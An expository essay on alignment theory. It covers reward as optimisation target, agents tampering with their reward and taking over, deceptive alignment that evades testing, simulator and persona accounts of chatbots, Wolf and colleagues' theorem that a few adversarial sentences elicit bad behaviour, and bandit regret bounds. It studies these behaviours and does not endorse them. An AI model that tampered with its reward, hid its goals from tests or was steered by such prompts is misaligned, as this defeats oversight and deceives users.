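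Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press causes an update that makes trash-collecting actions more probable. Later the robot comes to understand that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason to expect it to try to press the button, since training has never reinforced actions aimed at the button. If the training took place in a blue room, blue walls would also have been present whenever the robot was rewarded, but few people would expect it to pursue blue walls. The usual reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that pursue it.

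This story goes further than the update rule supports. Turner claimed in the original essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but in November 2022 he withdrew the claim as not true in general. He now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Many changes inside a network could have that effect, and which of them occurs is an empirical question. Turner does not claim to be certain of his account.

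Turner's case against the convergence theorems is firmer, because it is based on their assumptions. The theorems for algorithms such as Q-learning require the learner to keep trying every action in every state. If our robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own button at each step and trains for 10,000 steps, the chance that it ever presses the button is about 1%. In the other 99% of runs, the size of the reward for pressing the button has no effect on the weights. More exploration would change this, but a real robot cannot safely try everything. If the robot does press the button early, the update makes pressing more likely, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects.

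He expects that by then an intelligent robot that cares about trash will leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. This part of the argument assumes that the policy has goals, plans ahead and has a model of its own training, and that training is still going on. Once the weights are frozen, pressing the button doesn't update them, so the robot no longer has this reason to avoid it.

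A reviewer on the essay's page accepts its main point but thinks it goes a bit too far, since there are arguments for taking reward maximisation seriously as a hypothesis. Another objection is that even if reward only updates the network, choosing rewards carefully is still one of the few ways developers can shape it. Turner concedes two points that matter for chatbots. Training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because the tasks all have reward in common. He also had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pre-trained language model, which already has many concepts, including that of reward.

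### Agents that plan for reward

Some theoretical agents do pursue reward by definition. The best known is AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and discards those that its observations contradict. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Schematically,

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_\nu p(\nu \mid h_t)\, Q_\nu(h_t, a),$$

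where $\nu$ ranges over hypotheses and $Q_\nu(h_t,a)$ is the future reward that $\nu$ predicts if the agent takes action $a$ and acts as well as it can from then on. Reward appears here in the formula that picks the action, while in the policy gradient method it appears only in the formula that changes the weights. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward at any cost to people. But he knows of no reason to think that real systems trained by reinforcement learning approach AIXI as they improve, and so regards its behaviour as no guide to theirs. The restriction he added in 2023, to model-free policy gradient methods, leaves open what happens in systems that do plan with a model of the world.

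Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) discuss those systems in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and argue that it can never tell a message about the goal from the thing the message refers to. If people send a large reward when something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent an incentive to take control of how it receives reward. In a popular account that The Decoder republished, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

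Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. His example is a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The "distal" hypothesis is that reward depends on the state of the world, while the "proximal" hypothesis is that it depends on the number that reaches the computer. The two hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the camera.

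Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. This would raise the reward to 1 if the proximal hypothesis is true and change nothing if the distal one is. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of just 5%, holding up the card raises the expected reward by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 at every step, so it is worth trying unless the agent would lose more reward than that by doing it. An agent that gave the proximal hypothesis a probability of one in a billion would probably not try it.

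The argument therefore depends on several assumptions, which apply to different objects.

| Assumption | What has to satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about what produces reward and revises them as rewards arrive | A learner that still receives rewards |
| It has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis | A learner; in a neural network, the bias comes from the training algorithm and data |
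| It tests the hypotheses when testing is cheap | Both, since a policy carries out the test and a learner has to use the result |
| It chooses actions by planning for predicted reward | The policy |
| It is able to interfere with its reward and to outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it | The policy, given the actions open to it |

AIXI satisfies the first four by design, because a single object both learns and acts. It would also satisfy the last if it had enough scope for action. In policy gradient training, the algorithm receives the rewards but does not form hypotheses or plan. The network chooses the actions and need not represent reward, and after release it usually receives none. To apply Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's conclusion to a frozen chatbot, we would also have to assume that the network itself learned to model reward, plans to obtain it, and can revise its beliefs from what it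 reads.

So their conclusion and Turner's essay conflict less than the titles suggest. An agent that plans for reward over a long period has a reason to take control of it, and Turner says the same about AIXI. The remaining dispute is whether training produces such agents. In a reply to Turner about networks trained on bandit problems, Gwern Branwen argues that even model-free methods can produce them.

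Cohen also describes designs that would escape the argument. A myopic agent, which cares only about the next hour's reward, could hardly take over the world in time to benefit. It could still learn from all its earlier sessions, because how far ahead an agent cares about reward doesn't limit how much past experience it can use. For an imitation learner, which predicts what a person would do, seizing power would be an obvious mistake, since no human has ever taken over the world. Cohen would prefer developers to build nothing else. A base model is close to an imitation learner, but post-training adds reward, so this reassurance does not fully apply to a chatbot.

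### What selection favours

A trained network may not have the goal it was trained on, so we can ask which kinds of network training tends to produce. John Wentworth's selection theorems, a research programme from 2021, address this question for selection processes in general, including evolution and markets as well as machine learning. A selection theorem describes what structure such a process favours across a broad class of environments. Its premise is about something like a learning process and its conclusion is about the policy, so the programme aims to prove what would otherwise be a bridging assumption.

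In a standard gambling example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and gamblers can bet at even odds as often as they like. Staking everything on heads in each round maximises expected wealth, but the first tail ruins the gambler. Gamblers who stake half their wealth typically lose about 3% per round. Staking a fifth gives the best typical growth, about 2% per round. After a thousand rounds, the gamblers who stake a fifth will almost certainly hold nearly all the money. They behave as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth.

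None of these gamblers needs to know what a logarithm is. One might work out the best stake from the odds, while another always bets a fifth out of habit. Selection with this coin can't separate the two. If the chance of heads rises to 70%, the best stake becomes two fifths, and only the first gambler adapts. A theorem about what selection favours therefore describes behaviour in the environments where selection took place, and claims about the internal process behind that behaviour need further assumptions.

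The same problem arises for the hope that selection favours agents with a recognisable design, such as a world model feeding into a separate planner. Commenters on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* debate whether any such agent could be used to construct many others that perform equally well but do not divide neatly into those parts. If so, good performance alone is no evidence of the design. One would have to show that training favours it for some other reason, for example because it takes fewer parameters to specify.

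A more recent account, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025), applies the idea to the motivations of AI systems. On this account, we should expect a system to have motivations that make it behave in ways that cause training to select those motivations. Several kinds of motivation fit this description. A system might seek reward, or whatever else gets it selected, for its own sake. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training to keep its influence afterwards. Or it might have a mix of drives, each suited to certain contexts, that together happen to produce good behaviour.

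On this account, Turner's essay and its critics describe competing candidates. Reward-seeking and caring about putting trash away are both among the motivations that fit. The principle rules out a robot that hates cleaning and behaves accordingly, since training would soon change it. To choose among the rest, we need to know which motivations training produces most easily, for instance whether they tend to be simple ones or ones that the pre-trained model already had.

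### Extracting a world model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a policy is competent at many different goals, its behaviour determines an approximate model of its environment. The paper also circulates as *General agents need world models*.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state in full, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The last condition excludes traps like the heaven and hell of the earlier example. For any state, action and possible next state, $p$ is the probability that the action leads from the first state to the second. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards,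 or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. If $n$ is greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate $\hat p$ calculated from the policy alone satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)} \cdot p(1-p)}.$$

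If the true probability is 0.75 and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate at goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent achieves only 10%, the bound rises to 0.19, but at depth 1,001 it falls to 0.061. Even a mostly unsuccessful agent must therefore contain accurate information about its environment if the goals are deep enough. Relative to the true probability, the bound is weakest for rare events, which an imperfect agent may not need to know about.

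The extraction works by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose that the mouse on the ice can return to the middle square as often as it likes, and that going right succeeds 75% of the time. We tell it to try going right 100 times and to end up with either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$. The algorithm uses incompatible alternatives, so the mouse's actions reveal which one it is pursuing. The median number of successes is 75, so an optimal mouse aims for "more than $r$" while $r$ is 74 or lower, and for "at most $r$" once $r$ reaches 75. We see the switch, divide 75 by 100, and recover the probability without stepping on the ice ourselves. A less reliable mouse, with a larger $\delta$, may switch a little early or late.

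Throughout the procedure, the weights stay the same and only the goal in the input changes. In the experiment with retrained spectators, the probability showed up only in a pattern across many training runs. Here a single frozen network has to produce the whole pattern, so the theorem describes the policy. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy came about and would apply equally to one written by hand, although Richens and colleagues write that the agent "must have learned" its world model.

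They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumption. These agents were trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth they failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for them. Nevertheless, the recovered probabilities had low average error, which fell at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents came to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging evidence, though from a tiny environment, that the result still holds under some departure from its assumptions.

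The result depends on foresight. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because it can choose the action most likely to work without estimating how likely it is to work.

The word "contain" in the title means that the policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they do not prove the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table that lists a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, and we could extract the transition probabilities from it, although it does no planning and has no part that anyone would call a model. The policy also need not contain all the causal knowledge that a policy oracle does. If two features of the environment always change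 together, an agent may pursue every goal perfectly without its policy showing which feature influences the other, but it would need to know this to cope with interventions on one of them.

To apply the theorem to a chatbot, we would need to show that the chatbot performs well at a suitable family of long goals. We would also have to account for the chatbot seeing only a small part of the world, because the proof covers only agents that see all of it.

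### One training record, many goals

The theorem also does not identify the policy's own goal, which the case for the policy most needs. The experimenter supplies a goal and recovers the model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring the goal from behaviour and a model of the environment. With a released chatbot, we can assume neither the goal nor the model. We can ask it to pursue a goal, but that does not show what it would pursue when the instruction is unclear or conflicts with something else the network learned to value.

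The training record alone isn't enough to settle this, as the red goal example showed. If the only premise a theorem has about a policy is its training reward, the theorem's conclusion must be the same for every policy that acts the same way in training.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button during training always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. One network's goal is to press the button and another's is to have the lamp on, so both press the button as often as they can. A careful observer could infer that the lamp matters, because the reward arrives when the lamp lights up and not when the button is pressed. But training compares networks by their actions, and these two act the same way, so the timing of the reward does not favor either one.

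Developers could cut the wire in some training runs, so that the network whose only goal is to press the button would waste time and lose reward. This would rule out one alternative to the intended goal. Another network might have the goal of getting light onto the sensor that measures the lamp, and separating that goal from the intended one would take a different change to the environment. Varied training narrows the range of goals that fit, but it is not generally guaranteed to leave only the intended one.

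Which of the remaining goals a network learns depends on the training algorithm's inductive biases, which may not lead to the right one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pursuing a proxy can take less computation than pursuing the base objective. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chances of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain requires much less reasoning. A network with limited time to compute might similarly do better in training by valuing a convenient proxy than by working out each time how its actions affect the base objective.

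More testing before release would catch many such proxies, since testers can build environments where the proxies lead to different behaviour. Testing works less well against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a capable network with the wrong goal behaves as though it had the right one. Such a network would pass a test with the wire cut, or any other test it recognised as one. Its behaviour would reveal the wrong goal only in a situation it mistook for real use.

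## The case for the simulated character

The goals in these examples, such as pressing a button or keeping a lamp lit, belonged to the network if they belonged to anything. With a language model, goals could also belong to the characters in the text it writes. Suppose a base model continues a story in which a general argues for war and a minister argues for peace, and it writes equally persuasive speeches for both. We can say that the general wants war, the minister wants peace, and the network predicts what each of them would say. If we attributed both goals to the network instead, we would have to conclude that it wants war and peace at once.

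### Simulators and role play

The pseudonymous writer janus set out this view in 2022, calling the network a simulator and the people and things in its text simulacra. The simulator relates to the simulacra much as the laws of physics relate to the objects that obey them. A student's wrong answer in an exam is evidence about the student, not about the laws of physics, which also govern students who answer correctly. Similarly, there may be no single answer to whether a model knows a fact, since one character will state it and another will get it wrong.

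Simulacra need not be agents. Bereska and Gavves (2023) compare two prompts in *Taming Simulators*. The first is for a description of a quiet forest with a stream, and the resulting text contains nobody with a goal. The second is for a speech about the importance of recycling, which gives the text a speaker trying to persuade an audience. The same network could generate both, so whether there is an agent depends on the text.

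Jacob Andreas argued, also in 2022, that a language model infers from a prompt what kind of agent is likely to have written it, and that this inference shapes what the model writes next. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot's conversation as role play, which lets us use everyday words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the network that produces it.

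### Why predicting differs from choosing

Pre-training gives a mathematical reason to keep the network and its characters apart. Suppose the training text contains many stories about a mouse at a fork. The stories are identical up to that point, and the mouse turns right in 70% of them. If the network gives probability $p$ to "right", its average loss at the fork is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p),$$

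which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. A network that was certain of "right" would incur an infinite loss whenever a mouse turned left. The best predictor therefore splits its probability 70 to 30. But if turning right is better for the mouse, the best choice is to turn right every time. A theorem that assumes optimal choice does not apply to an ideal base model at this fork, though it may apply to a clever mouse in one of the stories.

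Pre-training also gives the network no practice in steering events, because the text already exists and a prediction cannot change what comes after it. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a story about a hero. Such stories usually contain enemies, so a good predictor will supply some, even though they harm the hero. They credit janus with the general hypothesis that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, though the model's own ability presumably limits how skilled they can be.

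This argument is weaker for a finished chatbot. In post-training, developers often reward a whole reply, and the words the network chooses early in the reply affect the later ones. The network can then get a higher reward by choosing words for their consequences. Bereska and Gavves therefore think that reinforcement learning from human feedback can turn the simulator into an agent with specific goals.

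### The persona selection model

*The persona selection model* gives a different account of post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots. They claim that a language model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, as the story of Linda and David illustrated. They also claim that post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that users of the finished system interact mainly with this persona.

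They do not present the idea as original, and credit janus, Andreas, Shanahan and others.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Developers who reward a reply should ask what sort of character would have written it, because training will make the Assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Although the two children may do much the same things, the first learns to be a bully and the second learns to act. In experiments, training a model on a narrow fault has also changed its behaviour in unrelated situations, which fits the prediction that training changes the Assistant's character.

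Marks and colleagues expect post-training to refine a character rather than build a new agent. They argue that a pre-trained network can already simulate people who pursue goals, and that this ability can serve almost any goal. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could have given the rewarded replies. They also expect training to reuse existing abilities, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes.

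Nothing guarantees this reuse. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so their goal-directed play cannot come from a character in a text. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training, or training on very unfamiliar tasks such as directly running hundreds of factories, might produce goals that belong to no persona. They have the impression that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they don't offer a measurement.

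### What else might have goals

If the Assistant is the only thing with goals, understanding it is enough to explain the system's goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything else has goals, and describe a range of views.

| View | What may have goals besides the Assistant | What a theorem about the Assistant could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing outside the simulated characters | Errors in the simulation and simple filters on its output |
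| Router | In a limited sense, the mechanism that picks the character | Aims that the system achieves by switching characters |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Distortions, if the actor is unfaithful to the part |
| Narrative | Arguably the story or its implied author | Turns of the plot that the Assistant does not intend |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, possibly with alien goals | Anything, since the network can override the Assistant |

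On the operating-system view, the network runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, just as the laws of physics govern people without having goals. Post-training may add something like a filter that blocks sexual content, but the filter has no goals either. The shoggoth view is named after a tentacled monster that cartoons of AI show wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant only because doing so serves its own goals, and it might stop in an extreme situation.

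The router view lies between these views. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged. The network could learn to try one character after another until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude compared with the characters it selects, so we should be able to predict its "goal" fairly well from the training.

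The other two views involve something more like a person. An actor playing Hamlet could make the character argue for higher pay for actors. A faithful actor would keep such opinions out of the performance, so we could predict it from the part alone. On the narrative view, the Assistant might be sincerely helpful and have no plan to go bad, but still do so because it is the hero of a story about corruption, like the television series *Breaking Bad*, and the plot leads there.

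Marks and colleagues call this discussion informal and point out that agency has no agreed definition. The views are hard to tell apart from ordinary conversations, because a shoggoth that always plays its part well would write the same text as an operating system would.

### Evidence about who is speaking

The theorem about the clever mouse in a story describes a character's behavior, $\pi_w(a \mid h, z)$. Other theorems describe how the text so far changes the probability that each character is speaking, $p_w(z \mid h)$.

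The basic mechanism is Bayes' rule. Suppose a careless character has a weight of 0.01, a careful one has the rest, and each sentence of the context is three times as probable if the careless character wrote it. After $n$ sentences, the odds on the careless character are

$$\frac{p_w(z \mid h)}{1 - p_w(z \mid h)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 3^n.$$

After five sentences the odds are 243 to 99, so the weight is 243/342, or about 0.71.

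| Sentences of context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the careless character | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.998 |

Making the careless character rarer to begin with gives little protection. An attacker needs five sentences to push the character's weight above one half if it starts at 0.01, and seven if it starts at 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction requires only about two more sentences, because each sentence multiplies the odds of the careless character.

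The calculation assumes that a single character wrote the whole text and that only the evidence about its identity changes. If the network can switch characters partway through, we would also need to know what makes it switch.

### A theorem about good and bad components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this mechanism into a theorem. They choose a behaviour, such as politeness, and score every sentence on it from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. They then write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

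$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\, \mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{P}_+,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_-$ is an ill-behaved component and $\mathbb{P}_+$ a well-behaved one. The split by itself assumes little, since we could get one by sorting the sources of the training text into two groups. The theorem adds the following assumptions:

- The ill-behaved component has some weight, however small, so $\alpha > 0$.
- It stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$.
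- It remains distinguishable from the well-behaved component. However many of its own sentences have gone before, its next sentence carries on average more than $\beta$ units of evidence about which component wrote it. The unit is the logarithm of the ratio between the two components' probabilities for that sentence, so evidence of 3 to 1 counts as about 1.1.

Given these assumptions, for any small $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The guaranteed length of this prompt, in sentences, is

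$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 7.5, so eight sentences are enough. The proof uses a prompt drawn from the ill-behaved component, because sentences from that component are evidence for it.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. Under extra assumptions, if a developer puts well-behaved text at the start of every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of that text. In a back-and-forth conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker again has to write more. If the developer samples several replies and returns the best, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

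They tried the method on a chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. No one can simply extract the ill-behaved component of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Prompts from the copy made the original behave badly after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. For the behaviours they studied, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30, which puts the weight of the ill-behaved component below one in ten million. They estimated $\beta$ at between 5 and 20, large enough that a few sentences could overcome that weight. These estimates may be off to the extent that the copy differs from the true component.

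The estimated $\beta$ for a base model was about a fifth of that for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive. These two effects could cancel in the formula. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles $\log(1/\alpha)$, so if post-training also doubles $\beta$, the ratio $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ stays the same.

Some of the assumptions are open to doubt. A rude internet forum contains polite passages, and a villain in a novel may repent, so few natural components are ill-behaved after every prompt. This may not matter much, since an attacker would avoid prompts that lead to good behaviour. The assumption that the two components remain distinguishable is a more serious problem. A well-behaved novelist can write a villain's lines, so after several nasty sentences the well-behaved component might continue the scene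 much as the ill-behaved one would. Each new sentence would then give less evidence about which component is writing, and the formula for the prompt's length would no longer hold. Wolf and colleagues discuss such cases, which lead to different prompt lengths.

The theorem does not cover a model from which training has completely removed the bad behaviour, and its measure of behaviour applies to the next sentence, not to a long reply as a whole. It describes how a frozen network responds to text, so developers may still be able to protect a system by limiting prompt length or screening prompts with another program.

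The proof doesn't require the ill-behaved component to have beliefs or goals, so the component could be a collection of offensive forum posts. The theorem shows how context could bring out a rare source of text, but it is not evidence that the source is an agent. But the theorem's conclusion is about the whole mixture, so we can apply it directly to the trained policy if we have reason to think the policy meets its assumptions.

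### Selecting a persona and realizing it

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, give a more detailed version of the split. Let $x$ be the task, $p$ an instruction that describes a persona, and $\tau$ the complete reply. They introduce a hidden persona state $z$, which represents how the persona's aims and principles apply to this task, and write

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q_\theta(z \mid x, p)\, P_\theta(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz.$$

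The factor $q_\theta$ describes persona selection, and $P_\theta$ describes persona realization, or how the selected state turns into a reply. The instruction $p$ does not appear in $P_\theta$ because the reply is assumed to be conditionally independent of $p$ given the task and the persona state.

Suppose the instruction is "You are Mara, a careful engineer, and your office is room 214", and a user asks where the office is. Either the persona state $z$ includes the room number, or the instruction affects the reply directly and the assumption fails. We could keep the assumption by including every detail of the instruction in $z$, but then $z$ would no longer be a compact description of a character. If the assumption holds for a reasonably compact $z$, it is useful for proofs, because a theorem about behavior on a task in a given persona state would hold whichever instruction produced that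 state.

Zhang and colleagues use the split between selection and realization to explain why the same persona instruction improves a model's performance on some tasks and harms it on others. Suppose a request leaves out essential information, and a model may respond in an inquiring state or a decisive one. With perfect realization, the inquiring state would be worth 0.9 and the decisive state 0.3. With the instruction, the model enters the inquiring state 60% of the time, so poor selection lowers the average by 0.24, from 0.9 to 0.66, even if realization is perfect. If the model's actual replies in the two states are worth 0.7 and 0.2, poor realization lowers the average by another 0.16, to 0.50.

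Zhang and colleagues prove that neither loss can be negative, which follows directly from how they define the ideal policy. Measuring the losses separately is harder because nobody can observe the persona state. For training, they instead use a feature they can observe, which is whether the reply takes the right general course, such as asking a question when information is missing.

### Honest characters in a deceptive system

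Some properties carry over from the characters to the system. If every character would give a certain harmful reply with a probability of at most 2%, the system's probability is also at most 2%, because it is a weighted average of theirs. Honesty does not carry over in this way, because it depends on what the speaker believes, and different characters believe different things.

Marks and colleagues give an example with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. One possible result is a dishonest version of Alice, who knows what happened and pretends not to. Another is a network that usually writes as Alice but switches to Bob when the Olympics come up, and Bob honestly replies that he doesn't know. Neither character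 lies in the second case, but a user who takes them for a single speaker is deceived about what the network can answer.

Here the deception comes from how the character is selected, which depends on the question. A proof that every character is honest covers only what each one writes once selected. To conclude that the system is honest, we would also need an assumption about selection, for example that the network does not select a character because that character doesn't know the answer. A system that switches between characters can also reveal more than any one of them would. If Alice would reveal only the first half of a password and Bob only the second, the system can reveal all of it. Similarly, a system can make inconsistent choices even if each of its characters chooses consistently.

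### Unstable characters and demanding predictions

One objection to the character view is that characters may not last. A character in a story can disappear when the scene changes, and even the Assistant sometimes disappears mid-conversation. Marks and colleagues mention that when users ask some chatbots to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output eventually degenerates into text resembling the training data. In another case, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and it replied with many lines of computer code. The network had apparently treated the conversation as part of a program, so the Assistant was no longer speaking. A theorem about the Assistant's long-term behaviour would also have to assume that the Assistant persists. However, these inputs are unusual and don't show how often the Assistant lapses in ordinary use.

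Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, raises a different problem, which is that predicting what an agent writes can take more ability than writing it. The internet might contain a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Someone could write the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A network that predicts text from left to right is given 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Factoring the product of very large primes is too hard, but the example shows that the training objective keeps rewarding ability beyond that of the people who wrote the text. An account of the writer's mind would leave out the factoring, because only the network does it.

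Defenders of the character view can reply that factoring a number is a calculation, not a goal. On the operating-system view, the network may do a lot of calculation to run its simulation. Yudkowsky's example is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that all of the system's intelligence belongs to its characters than against the claim that all of its goals do. But if the network has problem-solving abilities that belong to no character, post-training might build new goals on them.

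The network can also lack knowledge that the character should have. An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who makes the same mistake. Marks and colleagues distinguish this from a mistake that the author gives the chemist on purpose, and from figures that the author puts in the dialogue to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would count against their account, because there the words serve a purpose other than portraying the character. Odd errors by chatbots are therefore weak evidence either way, since we can usually attribute them to the limits of the network. A proof that assumes a competent chemist will also not apply if the network lacks the knowledge to portray one.

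## Whether a learner's guarantee survives freezing

Mathematicians have partly worked out what a regret bound for a learner implies about the choice that is fixed when learning stops. The simplest case is a row of slot machines.

### Cumulative and simple regret

A gambler can pull any of $K$ arms. Arm $i$ pays a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu_i$, which the gambler does not know. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest of these means. In round $t$ the gambler pulls arm $I_t$ and sees what it pays. After $n$ rounds the gambler names one arm, $J_n$, to play from then on. The cumulative regret $R_n$ and the simple regret $r_n$ are

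$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}), \qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain when cumulative regret matters and when simple regret does. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every bad choice harms a patient, so researchers should care about cumulative regret. A company testing face cream formulas can try as many bad ones as it likes, as long as the one it sells is good, so it should care about simple regret. Training a network before release is more like testing face cream, so simple regret is the more relevant measure.

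A bound on cumulative regret always gives some bound on simple regret. If the gambler picks one of the $n$ past rounds at random and names the arm pulled in that round, the expected simple regret equals the expected cumulative regret divided by $n$.

### Two arms and 10,000 pulls

Suppose there are two arms, the gap between their means is 0.2, and the gambler has 10,000 pulls. A gambler who pulls each arm 5,000 times loses 5,000 × 0.2 = 1,000 in total. The gambler then names the arm with the higher average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent rewards is likely to stray from its mean. Here it puts the probability of naming the wrong arm at no more than

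$$e^{-5000 \times 0.2^2} = e^{-200},$$

which is zero for any practical purpose.

A second gambler loses 100 on average, by pulling the worse arm an average of 500 times. If we freeze an action drawn at random from this gambler's history, it has a 5% chance of being the worse arm, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 on every later pull. The second gambler does ten times better while learning, but we can guarantee much less about the frozen choice.

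An average loss of 100 doesn't justify freezing the arm that the gambler pulled most often. The gambler might lose nothing in most runs but pull the worse arm just over half the time in almost 10% of runs. Freezing the most-pulled arm would then select the worse arm in those runs, for an expected loss of nearly 0.02 per pull.

To do better, we need to know more about the learner. UCB, a standard method, scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / T_i}$, where $T_i$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $i$. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. The bonus makes it return to arms it has rarely tried, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it explore more. The table applies Bubeck and colleagues' bounds to the two-armed example, with $\alpha = 2$.

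| How the learner pulls | What we freeze | Expected total loss while learning | Expected loss per pull after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Arm with the best average | 1,000 | At most $0.2\,e^{-200}$ |
| UCB | Most-pulled arm | At most 369 | At most 0.00000008 |
| UCB | Random past action | At most 369 | At most 0.037 |
| Any method that loses 100 | Random past action | 100 | 0.01 |

The two UCB rows describe the same learner with the same history, so the value of a guarantee after freezing depends largely on which part of the history we freeze.

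### The lower bound

However cleverly we choose what to freeze, low cumulative regret limits how small the simple regret can be. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for arms that pay either 0 or 1. Take any rule for pulling arms and any rule for naming one. Suppose that for every set of such arms, the expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function $\varepsilon(n)$. Now take any three or more arms whose means are all different and none of which is equal to 1. Then there is a constant $D$ and an order in which to arrange the arms such that

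$$\mathbb{E}\, r_n \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D \varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the second best. The theorem has to allow for rearranging the arms because a gambler who always names the first arm has no regret when the first arm happens to be the best.

The proof uses the fact that a learner with low regret quickly gives up on an arm that looks bad. Suppose three arms have means 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the best arm were broken and always paid 0, the 0.3 arm would be the best, so a learner with low regret would soon stop pulling the broken one, say after 20 pulls. When the 0.5 arm works, it still has about a one in a million chance of paying nothing 20 times in a row, and the learner then gives up on it as if it were broken. If the learner also tries the worst arm 20 times, that arm pays nothing all 20 times with a probability of about 12%. The best and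 worst arms then have identical records, so for at least one of the two ways of arranging them, the learner names the wrong arm at least half the time.

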